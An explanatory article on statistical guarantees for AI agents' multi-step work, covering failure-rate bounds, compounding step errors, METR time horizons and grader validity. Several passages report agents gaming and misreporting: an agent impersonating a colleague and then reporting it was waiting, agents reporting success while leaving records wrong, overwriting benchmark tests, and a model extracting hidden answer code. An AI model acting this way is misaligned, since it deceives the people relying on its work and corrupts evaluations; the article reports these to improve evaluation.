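# Statistical guarantees that AI agents complete multi-step tasks correctly

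## What a guarantee about an agent's work says

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and supporting software to take a sequence of actions that complete a task, such as looking up an order, issuing a payment and writing to the customer. A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often the agent's finished work is wrong, together with the conditions under which the bound holds and its confidence level. Researchers have recently begun to adapt methods for this from older fields, chiefly sampling inspection, software reliability and conformal prediction (a branch of statistics).

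Ordinary software testing does not work well for agents. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* that it assumes deterministic behaviour, whereas agents are probabilistic. An agent that completes a task correctly once may take a different route the next time and get it wrong, so one passed test is weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests in ten steps. The agent reads the request, verifies the customer's identity, finds the order, reads the refund policy, checks the purchase date, looks for an earlier refund, computes the amount, issues the payment, updates the ticket and sends a confirmation. A run is one attempt at one request, from the first action to the last. A run's trajectory is the record of each action and what the agent observed after it. Task success means that the finished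 run meets every stated requirement, including limits on side effects. In this example, the right customer must receive the right amount, the ticket must show it, and no other account may change.

A grader decides after a run whether it succeeded, and can be a test, a check of the final state, a model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a refund task much like this one, with several graders. One checks that the system shows a processed refund, another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, and a language model judges whether the reply explained the resolution clearly.

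The shop draws 300 of last month's requests at random and runs the agent once on each. The grader marks 12 runs as failures, an observed failure rate of 4%.

### Four claims that sound alike

People often confuse four claims that a test like this might seem to support:

1. The agent fails on at most some percentage of requests like last month's.
2. The agent succeeds every time on the same request.
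3. Of the results that an acceptance rule lets through, at most some percentage are wrong.
4. The refund that the agent has just issued to Ms Ortiz is correct.

The average failure rate is the simplest measure. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it in two stages. First, a task x is drawn at random from a population. The agent then succeeds on it with probability ρ(x), which is fixed for a given agent and grader but generally unknown. The average success rate is the mean of ρ(x) over the population, and the failure rate is one minus that. In their example, the population has two tasks, which are drawn with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent succeeds on them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. The average success rate is 0.35, which is not the success rate on either task.

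That gap matters to anyone who wants the agent to succeed every time. An agent that fails at random on 4% of runs, whatever the request, would produce about 12 failures in 300 single runs. So would an agent that always fails on 4% of requests and never fails on the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of mean success rates in general, which cannot distinguish predictable failure on specific tasks from random failure at the same rate. The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the probability that all k runs at the same task succeed. With five independent runs, the first agent has about an 82% chance (0.96⁵) of completing any given request every time, while the second has a 100% chance on most requests and zero on a few. The shop ran each request only once, so it cannot determine from its data which agent it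 has.

A claim about accepted results counts errors only among the results that a rule accepts. Suppose a verifier, a model that scores runs without knowing the true outcome, scores the 300 results, and a rule uses the scores to accept 240 and pass 60 to a person. If 3 of the 12 failures are among the 240, the error rate among accepted results is 3/240, or 1.25%. The agent still fails on 4% of requests, and the rule misses a quarter of the failures. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) states a claim of this type in full. The aim is to let a model judge as many trajectories as possible alone while keeping its error rate on those trajectories at or below a budget α with probability 1 − δ.

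### Why a sample cannot certify one run

Ms Ortiz's refund is either right or wrong, and the other 300 runs do not determine which. Treating a success rate as the probability that one particular result is right is a mistake statisticians know from confidence intervals. Before anyone collects data, a 95% procedure has a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains the true value. Once the interval has been computed, it either contains the value or doesn't, and *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* explains that the theory supports no further conclusion about that particular interval. The misreading is common even among people with long experience, according to a systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. A Bayesian can assign a probability that Ms Ortiz's refund is right, but that number depends on a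 prior and on what the Bayesian knows about her request.

A guarantee about the average failure rate does not bound the chance of failure for each request given its details. Suppose that 24 of the 300 requests involved a foreign currency and that all 12 failures were among them. The agent then failed on half of the foreign-currency requests and none of the others, so the 4% average is accurate but doesn't help a customer who paid in yen. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for a drug's effect on each patient. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients on average even if they are wrong for every patient under 25.

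Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that rules out the general version of this hope. If a method guaranteed its error rate for every individual case, with no assumption about how the data arise, its prediction intervals would have infinite expected length at almost every case whose exact features have no chance of recurring. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by slightly altering the population. They add, with a tiny probability, one extra case with features x and outcome y. A sample will almost certainly miss it, so the data look the same as before. Yet the guarantee must also hold at x in the altered population, where the outcome is y, so the method has to allow for y. Since x and y were arbitrary, it has to allow for nearly everything, nearly always. For an outcome that is either success or failure, at an error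 level of 5%, the method would have to include both possibilities at least 90% of the time. Refund requests in free text hardly ever repeat word for word, so the theorem comes close to applying to the shop.

Some weaker versions work better than others. Barber and colleagues tried asking for 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, and found that essentially no method beats the crude solution of demanding 99.5% coverage on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if a finite list of groups is named in advance, setting a separate threshold for each group gives a guarantee within each. This requires enough data from every group, and the shop has only 24 tests of foreign-currency requests.

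### Proofs and exhaustive checks

A proof, or a complete check of the output, applies to the specific result being checked and does not rely on how often the agent succeeded in the past. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) describes a deterministic engine that derives the certified quantities from fixed inputs, whichever language model proposed the design. The system issued no false certificates with either of two unrelated models, Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama, the weaker model, obtained certificates for 33 of 50 feasible goals, against 44 for Gemini, and most of the shortfall came from cases that ended without a verdict. When a simpler validator let the model supply the certified quantity itself, however, each model obtained a forged certificate in 1 of 25 cases.

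The shop could do something similar. A program can compare the amount paid to Ms Ortiz with the amount in the policy table, and compare every other account before and after the run. If the program and the records are correct and everything matches, the run met those two requirements, and no confidence level is needed. A person or a model still has to judge whether her photograph shows a damaged parcel. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) acknowledges that every certificate in its own architecture depends on model or human judgements outside the proof. A certificate can be formally correct and still mislead if one of those judgements is bad. It makes sense to use exact checks for the requirements that allow them and sampling for the rest.

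### Independence and exchangeability

Any claim that statistics can support needs an assumption about how test runs relate to one another and to future runs. The familiar assumption is independence. For the refund agent, it means that, with the underlying failure rate fixed, a failure on one sampled request doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. Statisticians usually also assume that every observation comes from the same distribution, and call the two assumptions together "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

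Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the joint distribution of the data stay the same when their order changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues give sampling without replacement from a finite list as a standard case. The shop's 300 requests are exchangeable because they were drawn this way from last month's list, so every order is equally likely. The draws are slightly dependent, since each failing request drawn leaves one fewer on the list, but this dependence is negligible if the list holds tens of thousands of requests.

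Repeated attempts are a more serious problem. If the shop had run 60 requests five times each, it would also have had 300 results, but they would not have been independent. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* observes that five attempts at the same booking task tend to succeed or fail together, because the difficulty lies mostly in the task. Similarly, 300 runs of ten steps do not provide 3,000 independent observations, because each step depends on what came before.

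*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further and calls i.i.d. assumptions untenable for agents, partly because identical instructions can yield different plans. That seems too strong, because probability models are meant to describe variation between runs, and Milletarì and Kundu treat it as repeated draws from one fixed distribution. The assumption fails when a shared cause affects many outcomes at once, such as an outage in the payment system on the day of the test, or when the agent changes partway through. Milletarì and Kundu call independent draws of tasks a modelling assumption, which deliberately chosen or related tasks may violate.

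### Average and high-confidence guarantees

Many acceptance rules depend on a threshold set using a calibration set, which consists of runs with known outcomes that are kept separate from the data used to build the score. An average guarantee bounds the error probability averaged over all possible calibration sets and new tasks. A high-confidence guarantee bounds the error rate for all but a small, stated share of those calibration sets.

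The shop's 12 failures show how much the two can differ. Suppose the shop accepts only results that score higher than all 12 failed runs, and that scores never tie. If the next failing run is exchangeable with those 12, it is equally likely to take any of the 13 places in the ranking, so it ranks highest and is accepted with probability 1/13, about 7.7%. That guarantee is an average over possible sets of 12 failures, and the shop's own set may have produced an unusually low threshold. If failing runs are independent draws, the probability that the threshold lets through more than a share t of future failing runs is (1 − t)¹², which is 28% for t = 10% and 7% for t = 20%. With 95% confidence, the shop can claim only that at most 22% of failing runs will be accepted, although the 7.7% average is also correct for the same rule and data.

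The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of calibration runs. The high-confidence version also needs the stronger assumption that the data are i.i.d. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the ranked calibration scores must settle close to their true distribution, which exchangeability alone does not ensure. *Learn then Bet* (2026), on rules for intervening in agent runs, repeats this caution for trajectories. A team that sets its threshold once and keeps it for a year has good reason to want the high-confidence version, while a team that recalibrates every week on fresh data can accept the other version because favorable and unfavorable calibration samples will average out.

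### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim names the task population, the agent version, the grader, the error bound and the confidence level.

The population comes first because the same 300 results can be used to estimate accuracy on those requests or on the wider population of similar requests. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction for test questions and urges evaluators to define which accuracy they mean. More runs on the same 300 requests would let the shop measure performance on those requests as precisely as it liked. The shop would still be uncertain about requests it never sampled, and the extra runs could not correct an unrepresentative mix.

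The agent version has to include the model, its surrounding software, and the tools, instructions and settings. Anthropic treats an agent under evaluation as the model and that software working together. If the shop swaps in a newer model, the claim keeps its form but the old numbers no longer apply, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* calls for new estimates from fresh runs.

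Two graders can score the same run differently. In an example from Anthropic, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. A grader that checks only the message will pass that run. Graders can also fail good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected answer.

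With 12 failures in 300, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper error bound of about 6.4% at 95% confidence, which the shop might round up to 6.5%. The confidence level means that if the shop repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the bounds it computed would be at or above the true failure rate. The bound counts a missing ticket note the same as a payment to a stranger, so Rabanser and colleagues measure the severity of failures separately.

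The shop can now write its claim in full:

> Version 3.2 of the refund agent fails with probability at most 6.5% when run once, with the listed model, instructions, tools and settings, on a refund request drawn at random from those received last month. A run fails if it does not pass the published check of payments, accounts and tickets. This bound holds with 95% confidence over the random draw of the 300 test requests.

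Compare this with a sentence that might appear in a brochure:

> In tests on 300 requests, version 3.2 of our refund agent proved at least 93.5% accurate, with 95% confidence.

The figures match, but the brochure's 300 requests could be simple ones that the engineers wrote before launch, and its grader could be a script that looks for the word "refunded" in the agent's last message. The brochure doesn't state its assumptions, so a reader can't check them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which covers certificates for agents that may have dangerous capabilities, says the main risk of such bounds is that people will use them as unconditional claims, and it prints its assumptions next to its results.

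## Why accurate steps do not ensure a correct task

The shop's bound of 6.5% comes from grading 300 finished runs. Engineers often have figures that are easier to collect for single steps, such as how often the agent finds the right order. But even if tests show that each of the refund agent's ten steps is right 99% of the time, engineers can't work out from that figure alone how often the customer gets the right refund.

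### Independent steps

The simplest model assumes that the steps are independent, that each succeeds with the same probability p, and that a single failed step makes the task fail. The chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. If p is 99%, the task succeeds 90.4% of the time over 10 steps and 36.6% over 100. For the shop, a 90.4% success rate would mean about 29 failures in 300 runs, but the grader found 12. An agent needs about 99.6% accuracy on each of ten such steps to succeed on 96% of requests.

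The same formula gives the longest task that an agent completes with at least some probability s. Taking logarithms of pⁿ ≥ s and dividing by ln(p), which is negative, gives n ≤ ln(s)/ln(p). An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can therefore complete up to 68 steps with at least a 50% chance of success, 10 steps with at least 90%, and one step with at least 99%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. When p is close to 1, the longest task an agent can complete with 50% probability is about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it raises the length from 68 steps to 138. The paper offers the formula as an illustration, and its own experiments contradict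 the assumption that accuracy is constant.

### When step failures are related

If each step still fails in 1% of runs but the failures need not be independent, the chance of at least one failure over 100 steps can be anything from 1% to 100%, depending on how the failures are spread across runs.

| How failures fall across runs of 100 steps | Runs with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| In 1% of runs, every step fails | 1% |
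| Half the tasks have 100% step accuracy, half have 98% | 43.4% |
| Every step fails independently | 63.4% |
| Exactly one step fails in every run, each step equally often | 100% |

If a task needs all of its hundred steps to succeed and each step fails 1% of the time, the task's failure rate can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It would be close to 1% if the failures mostly happened together, as when a bad login spoils every later step. The 100% upper limit is the sum of the hundred failure rates. This limit, called the union bound, holds however the failures depend on one another.

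The mixed population is probably the most realistic of the four. Tasks with 98% step accuracy succeed only 13.3% of the time over 100 steps, and the others always succeed, so the average success rate is 56.6%. Average step accuracy is still 99%, and the formula predicts 36.6% success at that accuracy. Such mixing can only raise success above the formula's prediction, because pⁿ curves upwards as p increases. The gap is small for short tasks (90.9% against 90.4% over ten steps) and grows with length.

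Confidence scores have the same problem. Suppose an agent reports a probability of success at every step and the shop multiplies these to get a probability for the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the product can be wrong even if every report is calibrated, meaning that steps reported at a given confidence succeed at that rate. In the paper's example, both steps of a two-step task succeed if a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. An agent that reports 50% at each step is calibrated, and the product of its reports is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the reports are still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

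For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. The coin examples have ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. Two steps at 99% leave little room for correlation to matter, since the joint success rate must lie between 98% and 99%. The room grows as steps are added, and beyond two steps the correlations between pairs no longer settle the answer.

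Multiplying step success rates gives the correct success rate for the whole task if each one is the probability that a step succeeds *given that every earlier step succeeded*. Estimating these probabilities requires runs with no errors so far, which become scarcer with each step. If steps are independent and each succeeds 99% of the time, only about 37 of every 100 runs reach step 101 without an error.

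Lin and colleagues first measured the correlation between step errors in chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains in each of four conditions. The correlation was near zero in three conditions and 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159) in the fourth, where the model answered a chain of mathematics questions in one shared context. This is weak evidence of correlation, because it is one small positive result among four tests, with no correction for multiple testing. The design also removed most of the ways one step can affect another. In the shared-context mathematics condition, the agent's overconfidence about single steps distorted the product of its reported confidences by 0.468, compared with 0.048 for dependence between steps.

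The second experiment used ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores in which each action changes what the agent can do next. An agent built on the model Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, with at most 50 steps each. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the route to the goal, as computed by an expert planner. They then measured the correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct, comparing attempts at the same game so that differences in difficulty would not create a correlation. It was 0.035, with an interval that barely excluded zero. Even so, multiplying the step accuracies underestimated the share of error-free runs, as one would expect when errors cluster in the same runs. Over the first 20 steps, the product was 0.490 and the measured share was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the measured share was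 0.274.

### A long task with no planning

Real tasks require planning, knowledge and execution, so a failure on a long task could come from any of them. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by supplying the plan and the knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running sum. Each word counted as one step, so the researchers could lengthen the task without making any step harder.

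In the basic version, each turn had one word and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. With constant accuracy per turn, this would happen only at about 95.5% or lower, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first step. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. The models found it easy to look up a value or add two numbers as separate tasks, and struggled mainly with keeping track of the sum.

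The decline might have occurred because the conversation grew longer or because it filled up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, so length mattered. It fell further as they inserted more errors, which showed that a model's own earlier errors also lower its later accuracy. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

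The effect disappeared in Qwen3 "thinking" models, which were trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Hiding older turns from the model also helped, although this only works on tasks where the older turns do not matter. Asking models to recheck their previous sum was less successful, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking.

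In this experiment, a single error fails the task, so self-conditioning after that error cannot reduce task accuracy any further. It does lower the average accuracy of later steps, because that average includes steps taken after an error. Multiplying these averages therefore gives a forecast of task accuracy that is too low. Self-conditioning does more harm on tasks where the agent could still have recovered from an error.

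Written reasoning also let models handle many more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its steps were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error per 10,000 steps. These were the leading models of September 2025. The figures are rough because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 samples of each model. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. A refund agent, for example, also has to choose among actions, and more than one sequence of actions may be right.

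### METR's time horizons and the constant failure rate

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human takes to do it. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR fitted a curve for each agent that relates its success rate to the logarithm of that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of one half. An agent with a horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

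METR measures an agent's horizon by how long tasks take humans, not by how many steps they require. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it needs, and treats METR's measure separately as a property of the agent. It describes the growth in METR's horizons as a measured trend, not a law, because researchers dispute whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether the results carry over to messier work. The estimates also depend on how METR scores runs in which the agent cheats.

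In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human could explain the shape of METR's data. One rationale is that a task consists of a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Under this model, success declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks, 80% of 19-minute tasks, and 99% of 52-second tasks.

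The model fitted the data reasonably well with one parameter per agent. METR's own curve has two, a horizon and a steepness, so it can fit declines that are not exponential. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) describes the extra parameter as the tradeoff for that flexibility.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), where t is human time, c sets the scale, and k describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Most agents had a k of around 0.6, and humans about 0.37. The better fit alone did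 not persuade him, because an extra parameter always improves the fit.

The difference matters a great deal for short tasks, where people want high reliability. If two agents both have a 50% horizon of one hour, but one has k = 1 and the other has k = 0.6, the first succeeds 6% of the time on a task that takes a person four hours, and the second 20%. On a one-minute task, they fail 1.1% and 5.8% of the time. A 50% horizon is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can keep failures on short refund requests below 6.5%. In Hamilton's comparison, the log-logistic curve, which is the type METR uses, fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

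The falling hazard may also be an artefact of mixing tasks of different difficulty. In the population where half the tasks have 100% step accuracy and half have 98%, 1% of runs fail at the first step. By step 101, 88% of the runs still free of errors are on the easy tasks, and only 0.23% of the error-free runs fail at that step. The failure rate has fallen by three quarters, although it never changed within any task. Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If METR's curve has a steepness parameter below 1, tasks whose hazards fall, stay constant or rise could all have produced the same curve, given the right spread of difficulty, and more data of the same kind would not show which kind did.

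Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether its hazard is constant. If it is, two independent runs are as likely to both succeed as one run on a version of the task twice as long. If the hazard falls during the task, the second half of the longer version is easier than the first, so the single run would have to be more than twice as long to be equally hard. If the hazard rises, less than twice as long is enough. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. For the five leading models in METR's first release, all the intervals calculated from runs in separate batches indicated less than twice the length, which is evidence against a constant or falling hazard. In the updated release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. No model's interval lay entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard.

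These results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Zhao assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that a long task behaves like a short one carried on for longer. If the time humans take is only a loose measure of difficulty, that could also make the hazard appear to rise.

The assumption about long tasks is the hardest to accept. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built families of tasks in four settings by adding necessary steps or combining tasks, and collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude agents. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors, such as forgetting a constraint given at the start, came to dominate. A language model classified most of the failures, after its labels were checked against human labels on 40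 trajectories. Longer tasks seem to introduce new kinds of errors as well as more chances to make the old ones.

The constant rate is best treated as a convenient first approximation. Hamilton's fits are evidence against it as a description of the overall curve, but they cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. Zhao's test suggests that the hazard rises, as does the running-sum experiment, where smaller models became less accurate over time even with a correct history. Settling the question will take more experiments that vary the length of the same task.

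### Recovery and irreversible actions

The pⁿ formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, which is often too pessimistic. If the refund agent mistypes an order number and the database returns nothing, it can try again. If an agent immediately repairs 80% of its errors, a 1% failure rate per step becomes an effective rate of 0.2%, and the success rate over 100 independent steps rises from 36.6% to 81.9%.

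But repairing an error does not always save the task. In the ALFWorld experiment, Lin and colleagues examined runs after the first wrong step. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Only 10% of them succeeded, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, did slightly worse at 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the damage, which used up the 50-step limit. Difficulty may also contribute, since harder games probably produce both more errors and more failures.

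Some errors cannot be undone. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. The refund agent can correct a wrong amount by recalculating it until the eighth step, when it issues the payment. After that, restoring the agent to an earlier state will not bring the money back. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a restored agent may even repeat a payment it has already made.

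In one reported run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and each report would look harmless on its own.

Long delays between an error and its visible effect appear to be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. The original fault typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically took another 67% of the run's length to show. In 72% of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault.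 That last result overstates the problem, because a run in which a response removed the fault would probably have succeeded and so been left out of a sample of failed runs.

### What counts as a correct step

This arithmetic requires labeling each step correct or incorrect, and the right label is often unclear. Suppose the refund agent searches for an earlier refund under the customer's current email address. The customer used a different address last time, so the search returns nothing, and the agent pays her twice. The sixth step could be labeled incorrect because it missed the earlier refund, or correct because the agent ran the search it was supposed to run and reported the result accurately.

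One could instead call a step correct if the task can still succeed after it. The search was correct under that rule, because the agent could have searched again by order number. The mistake was the payment at step eight. Lin and colleagues point out that under this rule a task succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct, which rules out the anti-correlated coin example. But nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible, and estimating it is as hard as estimating the reliability of the whole run.

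The results depend on which rule defines a correct step. With Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, the correlation rose from 0.035 to 0.395 when a step had to make progress to count as correct. Under the lenient rule, a run could also fail without any wrong step. Of the 311 runs in which no step lengthened the route to the goal, about 68 still failed, because an agent can use its whole budget on actions that neither help nor harm.

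People who read the same trajectory can also disagree about which step was at fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their annotations with human labels of the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, they placed the original fault before that step. Both answers can be right, because an agent may form a false belief and still have a chance to correct it much later.

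The number of steps also depends partly on how they are counted. Wang, Bai and colleagues count the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, while a log records the actions the agent actually took, including retries. If the shop's log recorded every database call separately, the same refund might count as 25 steps instead of 10. The 96% success rate for refunds would then correspond to 99.84% per independent step instead of 99.6%, even though just as many customers would receive the wrong refund.

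## Deciding whether a run succeeded

The shop's count of 12 failures comes from its grader, but a grader can pass wrong refunds and fail correct ones. The 6.5% bound therefore limits how often a run fails the published check, which may differ from how often a customer gets the wrong refund. The two rates would be equal if runs passed the check when, and only when, the agent completed the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this condition outcome validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

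### Four kinds of grader

Tests, final-state checks, model judges and human reviewers can all err in both directions.

| Grader | A failure it can miss | A success it can wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the output | The message confirms the refund, but the agent never issued the payment | The message says "forty dollars" and the test looks for "$40" |
| Check of the final state | The agent paid without verifying the customer's identity | The policy allows a refund or store credit, and the expected state lists only the refund |
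| Model judge | The agent misread the policy and explained the wrong amount convincingly | The agent found the order by an unusual but valid route |
| Human review | A tired reviewer overlooks one wrong digit in an account number | The reviewer dislikes the wording of the message |

Output tests are easy to run and usually repeatable, but they cover only what their writer thought of. A search for the word "refunded" will pass the message "your order has not been refunded" unless the test handles negation. Zhu and colleagues include negation in their checklist. Tests of code have similar gaps. KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write programs for graphics processors, tested each program on random numbers but never varied the data's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

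Checking the final state works better for refunds, because the shop mostly cares about what happened to the money. According to the checklist, the expected state should include every acceptable outcome, the comparison should also cover records the agent should have left alone, and the state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to pass.

### How a correct balance can hide a forbidden action

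Suppose the agent sends Ms Ortiz's refund to another customer called Ortiz, notices the mistake, reverses the payment and pays the right account. Every balance is correct at the end, so comparing the accounts before and after the run doesn't reveal the mistaken payment. The agent may also have emailed the other customer the details of Ms Ortiz's order.

A skipped identity check is even harder to detect, because if the request is genuine, the final records look exactly as they would after a proper run. An agent that never verifies anyone could score perfectly on 300 genuine requests and then pay an impostor. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes the general point that grading agents that operate a computer by final state ignores how they got there.

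In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a test environment in which each run starts from a fresh copy of a simulated company's records. After the run, a program identifies the side effects from the starting state, the final state and the trajectory. A run passes only if every check on the state and the side effects holds, and 30 of the 507 tasks also have requirements for the final message. For a partial refund, the checks cover the state of the order, the refund itself and whether the agent modified any unrelated customer or item.

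Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models by their main visible fault. On average, 10.3% were wrong state updates, in which the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. The share ranged from 1.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 27.8% for o3-pro. A grader that relied on the agent's own report would pass some of these runs.

Li and colleagues also removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, so that agents could succeed by any valid route. That is sensible for a benchmark, but verifying a customer's identity may only involve reading a record, which leaves no side effect to check. The shop should add a rule that the identity check must appear in the log before the payment. It should limit such rules to steps that its policy requires, or it will fail agents that do the job in a different order.

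### Empty successes and cheating

Some graders pass agents that do nothing. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The right response is to refuse, and the benchmark counted the task as successful if the database stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

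The shop could make the same mistake. If 30 of its 300 requests fall outside the refund policy, a grader that checks only the accounts will pass an idle agent on all 30. The shop could fix this by also requiring the agent to send a message that correctly explains the refusal. It can also run an idle agent through the grader before testing the real one, which takes little effort and would reveal the flaw if the idle agent passed any requests.

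Some agents could pass by tampering with the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the files and overwrite them without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with a statement that is always true and score 100% without completing any jobs. They found flaws in outcome validity in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed. Some errors lowered scores instead. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in the benchmark OSWorld, which reduced one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

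Cheating can matter more than anything else in the data. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules:

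| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same set of runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which made that estimate's interval very wide.

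Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for someone who relies on the finished work, because a run that steals the answer has not met the requirements of the task. The rule may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not existed. METR also suspects that the amount of cheating depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the task. Anyone who reports an agent's failure rate should state how the grader looks for and scores cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success under any of the three rules.

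### Audits of automated tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, expert engineers screened it for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

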